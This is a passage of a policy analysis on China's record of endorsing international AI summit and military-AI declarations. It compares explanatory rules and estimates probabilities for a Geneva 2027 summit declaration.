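But the United States and Russia also allowed the decision, and neither did so out of enthusiasm for UN governance of AI. Agreeing was fairly safe for all three countries because each can block the final instrument if it dislikes the wording, whereas a REAIM host can publish its text with whichever governments accept it.

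China may therefore care more about having a veto than about the UN itself. That would explain why it abstained on the General Assembly's autonomous weapons resolution, which a majority could pass without it, but accepted drafting by consensus in Geneva less than a year later. It also fits *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN on military AI in which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for governance based on "broad participation and extensive consensus".

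The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a body that works by consensus can adopt only texts that China accepts. China's objections there lead to softer wording or no agreement, never to China's absence from a list of endorsers. A better test will be whether China accepts specific restrictions as the drafting proceeds.

### Military secrecy and nuclear policy

The main objection to using any of these cases is that governments treat military AI differently from civil AI. A health ministry can describe how it tests a diagnostic model without helping an enemy, but an army that describes how it tests targeting software may reveal what the software can do and where it fails. Nuclear forces are even more sensitive because a state may want its rivals to remain unsure how its command systems work.

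Other countries' decisions support the objection. India and Israel endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement on civil AI in May 2024, then attended the military summit in September but did not endorse its blueprint. Both have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not officially acknowledge having them. China could likewise have different reasons for not endorsing the civil and military texts.

Nuclear weapons do not by themselves explain China's refusal, because the United States, Britain and France endorsed the blueprint with its nuclear paragraph. Pakistan, another nuclear power, endorsed the text from A Coruña. China also discusses human control in direct talks. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions.

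Different Chinese officials also handle the two summit series. Deputy directors-general from the foreign ministry's arms control department led the delegations to Seoul and A Coruña, while the science ministry sent the delegates to Bletchley and New Delhi. The arms control officials would presumably consult the armed forces, which have no obvious role in approving a civil text on AI safety or skills.

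The objection weakens some conclusions more than others. Secrecy gives China a reason to avoid detailed military promises, and that reason may not apply to civil matters, so its decisions in Seoul and A Coruña are only modest evidence that it would avoid a detailed civil declaration. They are even weaker evidence about civil risk thresholds, which no REAIM text contains. Even allowing for secrecy, the decisions still count against the ideas that China endorses texts to please friendly hosts and that a few references to the UN are enough to win it over.

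China's own proposals suggest that testing itself is not the obstacle, even in military matters. In its 2025 submission, China recommended a testing system based on the level of risk, with each country setting rules according to its "national conditions". The endorsers in A Coruña also left testing to national authorities, so the remaining disagreement may be about who writes the recommendations or about the requests for information that accompany them.

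## Can the pattern predict China's next decision?

An analyst can compare the explanations by turning each one into a condition that a declaration either meets or fails, then checking which conditions match China's decisions. A condition is necessary if China never endorsed a declaration that failed it, and sufficient if China endorsed every declaration that met it. Both labels describe only the cases so far, and China's decision at the next summit could change them.

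### Five conditions and four summits

The table takes one condition from each explanation.

| Condition | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Necessary so far | Sufficient so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: no mention of "shared values" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN: a leading role in AI governance | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, from one case |
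| Thresholds: no plan to identify them | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washington: the United States endorsed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Host: China had a listed place in every session | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, from two cases |
| China's decision | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | | |

Across the four summits, only two conditions are both necessary and sufficient for China's endorsement: the absence of "shared values" and the absence of a threshold plan. Their rows are identical, so we can't choose between them from the summits alone. A foreign ministry seems more likely to object to a plan that creates work for governments than to a vague phrase, but that is a judgement about how diplomats behave.

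The results also depend on which conditions the analyst picks. Development language would count as a necessary condition, but it doesn't help with forecasting because all four declarations contain it. If the fifth row used friendly relations with the host instead of full participation, New Delhi would be hard to classify because India and China were still repairing their relationship.

None of the three military declarations contains a threshold plan, yet China endorsed only one of them. Once these declarations are counted, the absence of a threshold plan is no longer sufficient for China's endorsement. The blueprint that China did not endorse in September 2024 resembles the New Delhi declaration, which it did endorse. Neither text gives the UN a leading role or plans thresholds, the United States endorsed both, and neither host is known to have kept China out of a session. Something else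 must explain China's opposite decisions, perhaps the blueprint's military subject or its firmer commitments.

A sixth condition, "no specific promises", would fit all seven declarations. But analysts could disagree about what counts as specific. A strict reader might even count Bletchley's sentence on developers' responsibility to test their models as a specific promise.

### How many rules fit the record

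Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, ways. The four summits each had a different combination, so 28 combinations have never occurred.

A complete prediction rule needs an answer for each of the 32 combinations. The four summits supply only four of those answers, so 2<sup>28</sup>, or about 268 million, different rules would have predicted all four correctly. Most of these rules are absurd, but several are sensible and give different predictions for declarations that a host might really write. For example, no summit has yet combined a threshold plan with full participation by China.

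New cases arrive slowly. At about one summit a year, filling the remaining combinations would take 28 years even if no combination ever repeated.

### Estimates from the record alone

A forecaster who trusts none of the explanations could just count endorsements. China endorsed three of the four declarations, which suggests a 75% chance that it will endorse the next one. But the same method would have given 100% after Bletchley, when there was only one case.

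Laplace's rule of succession avoids such extreme answers. After *s* endorsements in *n* cases, the estimated probability of another endorsement is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The formula adds one imaginary endorsement and one imaginary non-endorsement to the record. With no real cases, the estimate is 50%, and the imaginary cases have less effect as real ones accumulate.

The formula assumes that China has a fixed but unknown probability *p* of endorsing any declaration, and that before the first summit every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability of the actual sequence, three endorsements and one non-endorsement, is then *p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*). Weighting each value of *p* by this probability gives an average of 2/3, which is the area under *p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*), or 1/30, divided by the area under *p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*), or 1/20.

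The rule therefore gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 67%, for the four summits. The military declarations add one endorsement and two non-endorsements, which lowers the estimate to (4 + 1)/(7 + 2), or about 56%.

Both estimates are very uncertain. Under the same assumptions, the four summits give a 90% chance that *p* is between 34% and 92%. With all seven declarations, the range is 29% to 81%. A single decision also has a large effect. If China had endorsed the ministers' text in Seoul, the estimate for the next summit would be 83% instead of 67%.

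The rule's assumptions are also doubtful. Hosts learn from earlier summits and adjust their drafts, so the cases are not independent, and China's probability of endorsing surely depends on the text. Yet the rule gives the same estimate for a vague statement of support for AI skills as for a plan to have outsiders test Chinese models. The mathematics also doesn't determine whether to count the military declarations. Military secrecy is a reason to exclude them, but that leaves only four cases.

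### Three rules and where they disagree

Three simple rules are worth comparing.

The default rule is that China endorses any civil AI summit declaration open to it. It is right about three of the four summits.

Under the threshold rule, China endorses a text unless it contains a threshold-style commitment. Under the exclusion rule, China endorses a text unless it builds on an agreement from which the hosts excluded China. Both rules are right about all four decisions, but Seoul is the only one where they do better than the default rule.

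| Possible declaration | Default rule | Threshold rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad text on development, negotiated with China | Endorses | Endorses | Endorses |
| Broad text that the United States rejects, negotiated with China | Endorses | Endorses | Endorses |
| Threshold plan, negotiated with China | Endorses | Does not endorse | Endorses |
| Broad text that carries out an agreement made without China | Endorses | Endorses | Does not endorse |
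| Threshold plan that carries out an agreement made without China | Endorses | Does not endorse | Does not endorse |

The Seoul ministers' text belongs in the last row, where the threshold and exclusion rules lead to the same prediction. Their predictions would differ in the third and fourth rows, but no summit has produced either kind of text.

All three rules do badly on military AI, since each would have predicted that China would endorse three REAIM texts, and it endorsed one. Widening the threshold rule to cover any specific promise would make it fit the military record too. But the wider rule is harder to use in advance, because a forecaster would have to decide how specific is too specific before knowing China's answer.

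### What Switzerland has published about Geneva

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities, which are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit and will help shape its outcomes.

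The official announcements for the Geneva summit do not mention a declaration. Switzerland's Federal Council (2026) wants to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the summit. Participants in an expert consultation also preferred practical governance and "concrete tools that remain useful after the Summit", according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026). If the summit produces only tools and partnerships, there may be no list of endorsers and no Chinese decision to predict.

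Some kind of common text still seems likely, since all four earlier summits produced one and Swiss officials have hinted at another. In a June 2025 paper, later included in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), the Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA) wrote that a Geneva summit could consolidate guidelines on protecting human dignity and the common good. President Guy Parmelin spoke in New Delhi of building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), which reports on a speech by Rösti, the responsible minister, has a section headed "AI codex from Switzerland".

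#### Themes that China would like and dislike

Parts of the 2025 paper are close to what a Chinese diplomat might say. UVEK and EDA warned that the unequal distribution of computing power, data and knowledge could deepen digital divides. They cited American chip export controls as an example of measures that threaten to increase polarisation, and presented Switzerland as a bridge-builder between the great powers.

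They also proposed a summit of ministers, mainly because security for heads of state and government would cost several million francs more. That format would make a repeat of Seoul less likely, because it would have no separate leaders' session with its own text. The government now calls the summit "high-level", which leaves the format open.

Human rights could cause more difficulty. From the start, BAKOM presented the summit as a chance to highlight international law and fundamental rights. In July 2026, Rösti addressed the UN's Global Dialogue on behalf of about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He called for truly multistakeholder processes and AI "firmly anchored" in human rights, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also named arbitrary surveillance as a threat.

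China endorsed general human-rights wording in Paris, so a similar phrase in Geneva should not be an obstacle. A sentence condemning arbitrary surveillance would be more pointed, because Western governments often accuse China of it. But Rösti was speaking for a coalition, and a host that wants China's endorsement may leave out its firmest language. He also said that Switzerland wanted to emphasise the participation of developing countries in 2027, which China would welcome.

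#### Pressure for a text on severe risks

Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in October that members from every group in the Swiss parliament were calling for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, along with standards and independent testing. According to Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament adopt a cross-party motion demanding more ambition and the funding to match.

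The government has been less receptive to a treaty. Another motion, from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues, calls for Switzerland to use the summit to start work on a binding agreement on severe AI risks. The government partly shares the concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported that Rösti had already said in July that he wanted international AI regulation to be as lean as possible.

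Some of the pressure comes from abroad. *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reports that 22 heads of state and government called in September for stricter international oversight of the most capable AI systems. The Swiss government has not proposed a threshold plan, but it could add a modest one to satisfy its parliament and these leaders without starting treaty talks.

### Three possible Geneva declarations

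A broad development text would cover access to AI, skills, and trustworthy use in general terms, like the New Delhi declaration. All three rules predict that China would endorse it, and about 90% is a reasonable estimate of the probability. China could still refuse because of an unusually pointed passage on human rights, a diplomatic crisis or a late decision in Beijing.

The rules give conflicting predictions about whether China would accept a text with thresholds. China has more reason to accept one than it had in 2024, since Chinese bodies have written their own thresholds and the United States expects to exchange testing methods with China. In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative in Geneva inviting organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for evaluating AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues.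 This supports the idea that China will cooperate on testing when a Chinese body helps to set the terms.

China's decision would therefore depend heavily on the details of a threshold plan. China could most easily endorse a text in which each government sets its own thresholds and shares its methods through a UN body. It would find it much harder to accept a deadline for common thresholds, drafted by the AI safety institutes of a few countries. Without knowing which of these Switzerland might propose, a forecaster can hardly do better than even odds.

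China would probably not refuse a text just because the United States did, since it endorsed the Paris text that the United States rejected. The reason for an American refusal would be a better guide to China's decision than the refusal itself. If Washington objected to a large role for the UN, China would probably endorse the text and welcome the contrast. If Washington objected to detailed commitments, both countries might decline to endorse, as they did with the military text in A Coruña.

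Switzerland would probably soften the draft rather than lose the endorsement of the United States or China, because Parmelin's "commonly accepted" rules would mean little without the two countries whose companies lead in AI.

These judgements combine into one forecast. Suppose there is an 85% chance that a Geneva declaration has no threshold plan, and that China has a 90% chance of endorsing a declaration without one and a 50% chance of endorsing a declaration with one. The overall probability of endorsement is then 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50, or 84%. The inputs are guesses, but the forecast depends heavily on what Switzerland drafts. If a threshold plan became certain, the estimate would fall to 50% without any change in Chinese policy.

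### What has changed since New Delhi

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China now has its own international AI organisation to promote. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai and guided by the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Countries usually sign a founding agreement before they ratify it, so the organisation did not yet have 29 members.

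The organisation could make China either more or less willing to endorse a Geneva text. With its own forum, China depends less on Western-led summits for influence, so it loses less by refusing to endorse a declaration. But it may also want other governments to recognise the new body, and a summit declaration is a convenient way to get that recognition. The Paris text mentioned the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Switzerland could offer a similar mention.

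Switzerland might lose the American endorsement by making such an offer. The United States is building a coalition too. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. A reference to the UN would be safer for the hosts, and China would have little reason to object. Concordia AI reported that China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the UN in September 2025 that the new organisation could complement the UN's initiatives.

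#### China's year as APEC host

China also hosted APEC in 2026, which gave it practice drafting AI texts for a group that includes the United States. The 2025 meeting in South Korea produced an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. Concordia AI found that the initiative was mainly about AI development, with a reference to "security, accessibility, trustworthiness, and reliability". Xi then announced that AI would be on the agenda of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

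China's industry ministry hosted APEC's digital and AI ministers on 23 July 2026. Before the meeting, Tanner and colleagues expected it to produce a joint statement. The cyberspace regulator's forum the next day was to produce an initiative on AI development. None of the planned texts had safety as its main subject, which already shows what China prefers when it sets the agenda.

APEC texts are useful for predicting the wording of a Geneva declaration, because Swiss drafters can safely reuse any phrase that China and the United States have both accepted at APEC. They are less useful for predicting whether China will endorse the declaration, because APEC decides by consensus and has no list of signatories that China could decline to join.

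#### The UN dialogue in New York

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance will meet again in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit and at the same time as a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the dialogue's mandate currently provides for no meeting after that. China will presumably want the dialogue to continue. If its future is still unsettled in June, a sentence supporting it in the Geneva text would be valuable to China and unwelcome to the United States.

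In the consultations before the first dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that governments will also ask the Swiss to prioritize capacity-building. A host that wants many endorsers has a reason to lead with it, which makes the broad development text more likely.

### Early signs to watch

Drafts may become public about a month before the summit. The EU's first papers on the Paris and New Delhi texts date from four to five weeks before the final versions. On a similar timetable, the first papers on the Geneva text would date from the second half of May 2027.

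| Sign | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Switzerland announces a common text and how governments can join it | There will be a decision to predict, and a late endorsement may be possible |
| A Chinese official or scholar joins a drafting or working group | China has a fair chance to comment, as in New Delhi, so a later non-endorsement would point to the content |
| A smaller group of countries issues its own text first, without China | The exclusion rule predicts non-endorsement if the main text builds on it |
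| A draft includes thresholds, outside testing or a deadline | The threshold rule predicts non-endorsement, and the estimate should fall towards 50% |
| The threshold passage survives several drafts while China takes part | China may be willing to accept it, or the hosts may be willing to lose China |
| China supports work on thresholds at the New York dialogue | Its objection in Seoul was probably to the setting or the timing |
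| Chinese spokespeople mention themes from the draft shortly before the summit | China has probably decided to endorse, as before Paris |
| The United States announces that it will not endorse | Little by itself, unless it objects to commitments that China also dislikes |

An announcement that China will attend should hardly change the forecast, because China attended all four earlier summits, including the one in Seoul. The rank of its delegate is no better a guide. The foreign ministry's remarks in the final week before the summit are more useful, as they were before Paris.

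China's decision at Geneva may be easy to predict but reveal little about which rule is right. The default, threshold and exclusion rules all predict that China would endorse a broad development text, so an endorsement wouldn't distinguish between them. Under Laplace's rule, it would raise the estimate for the following summit from 67% to 71%. If China were not among the endorsers of such a text, all three predictions would be wrong and the estimate would fall to 57%.
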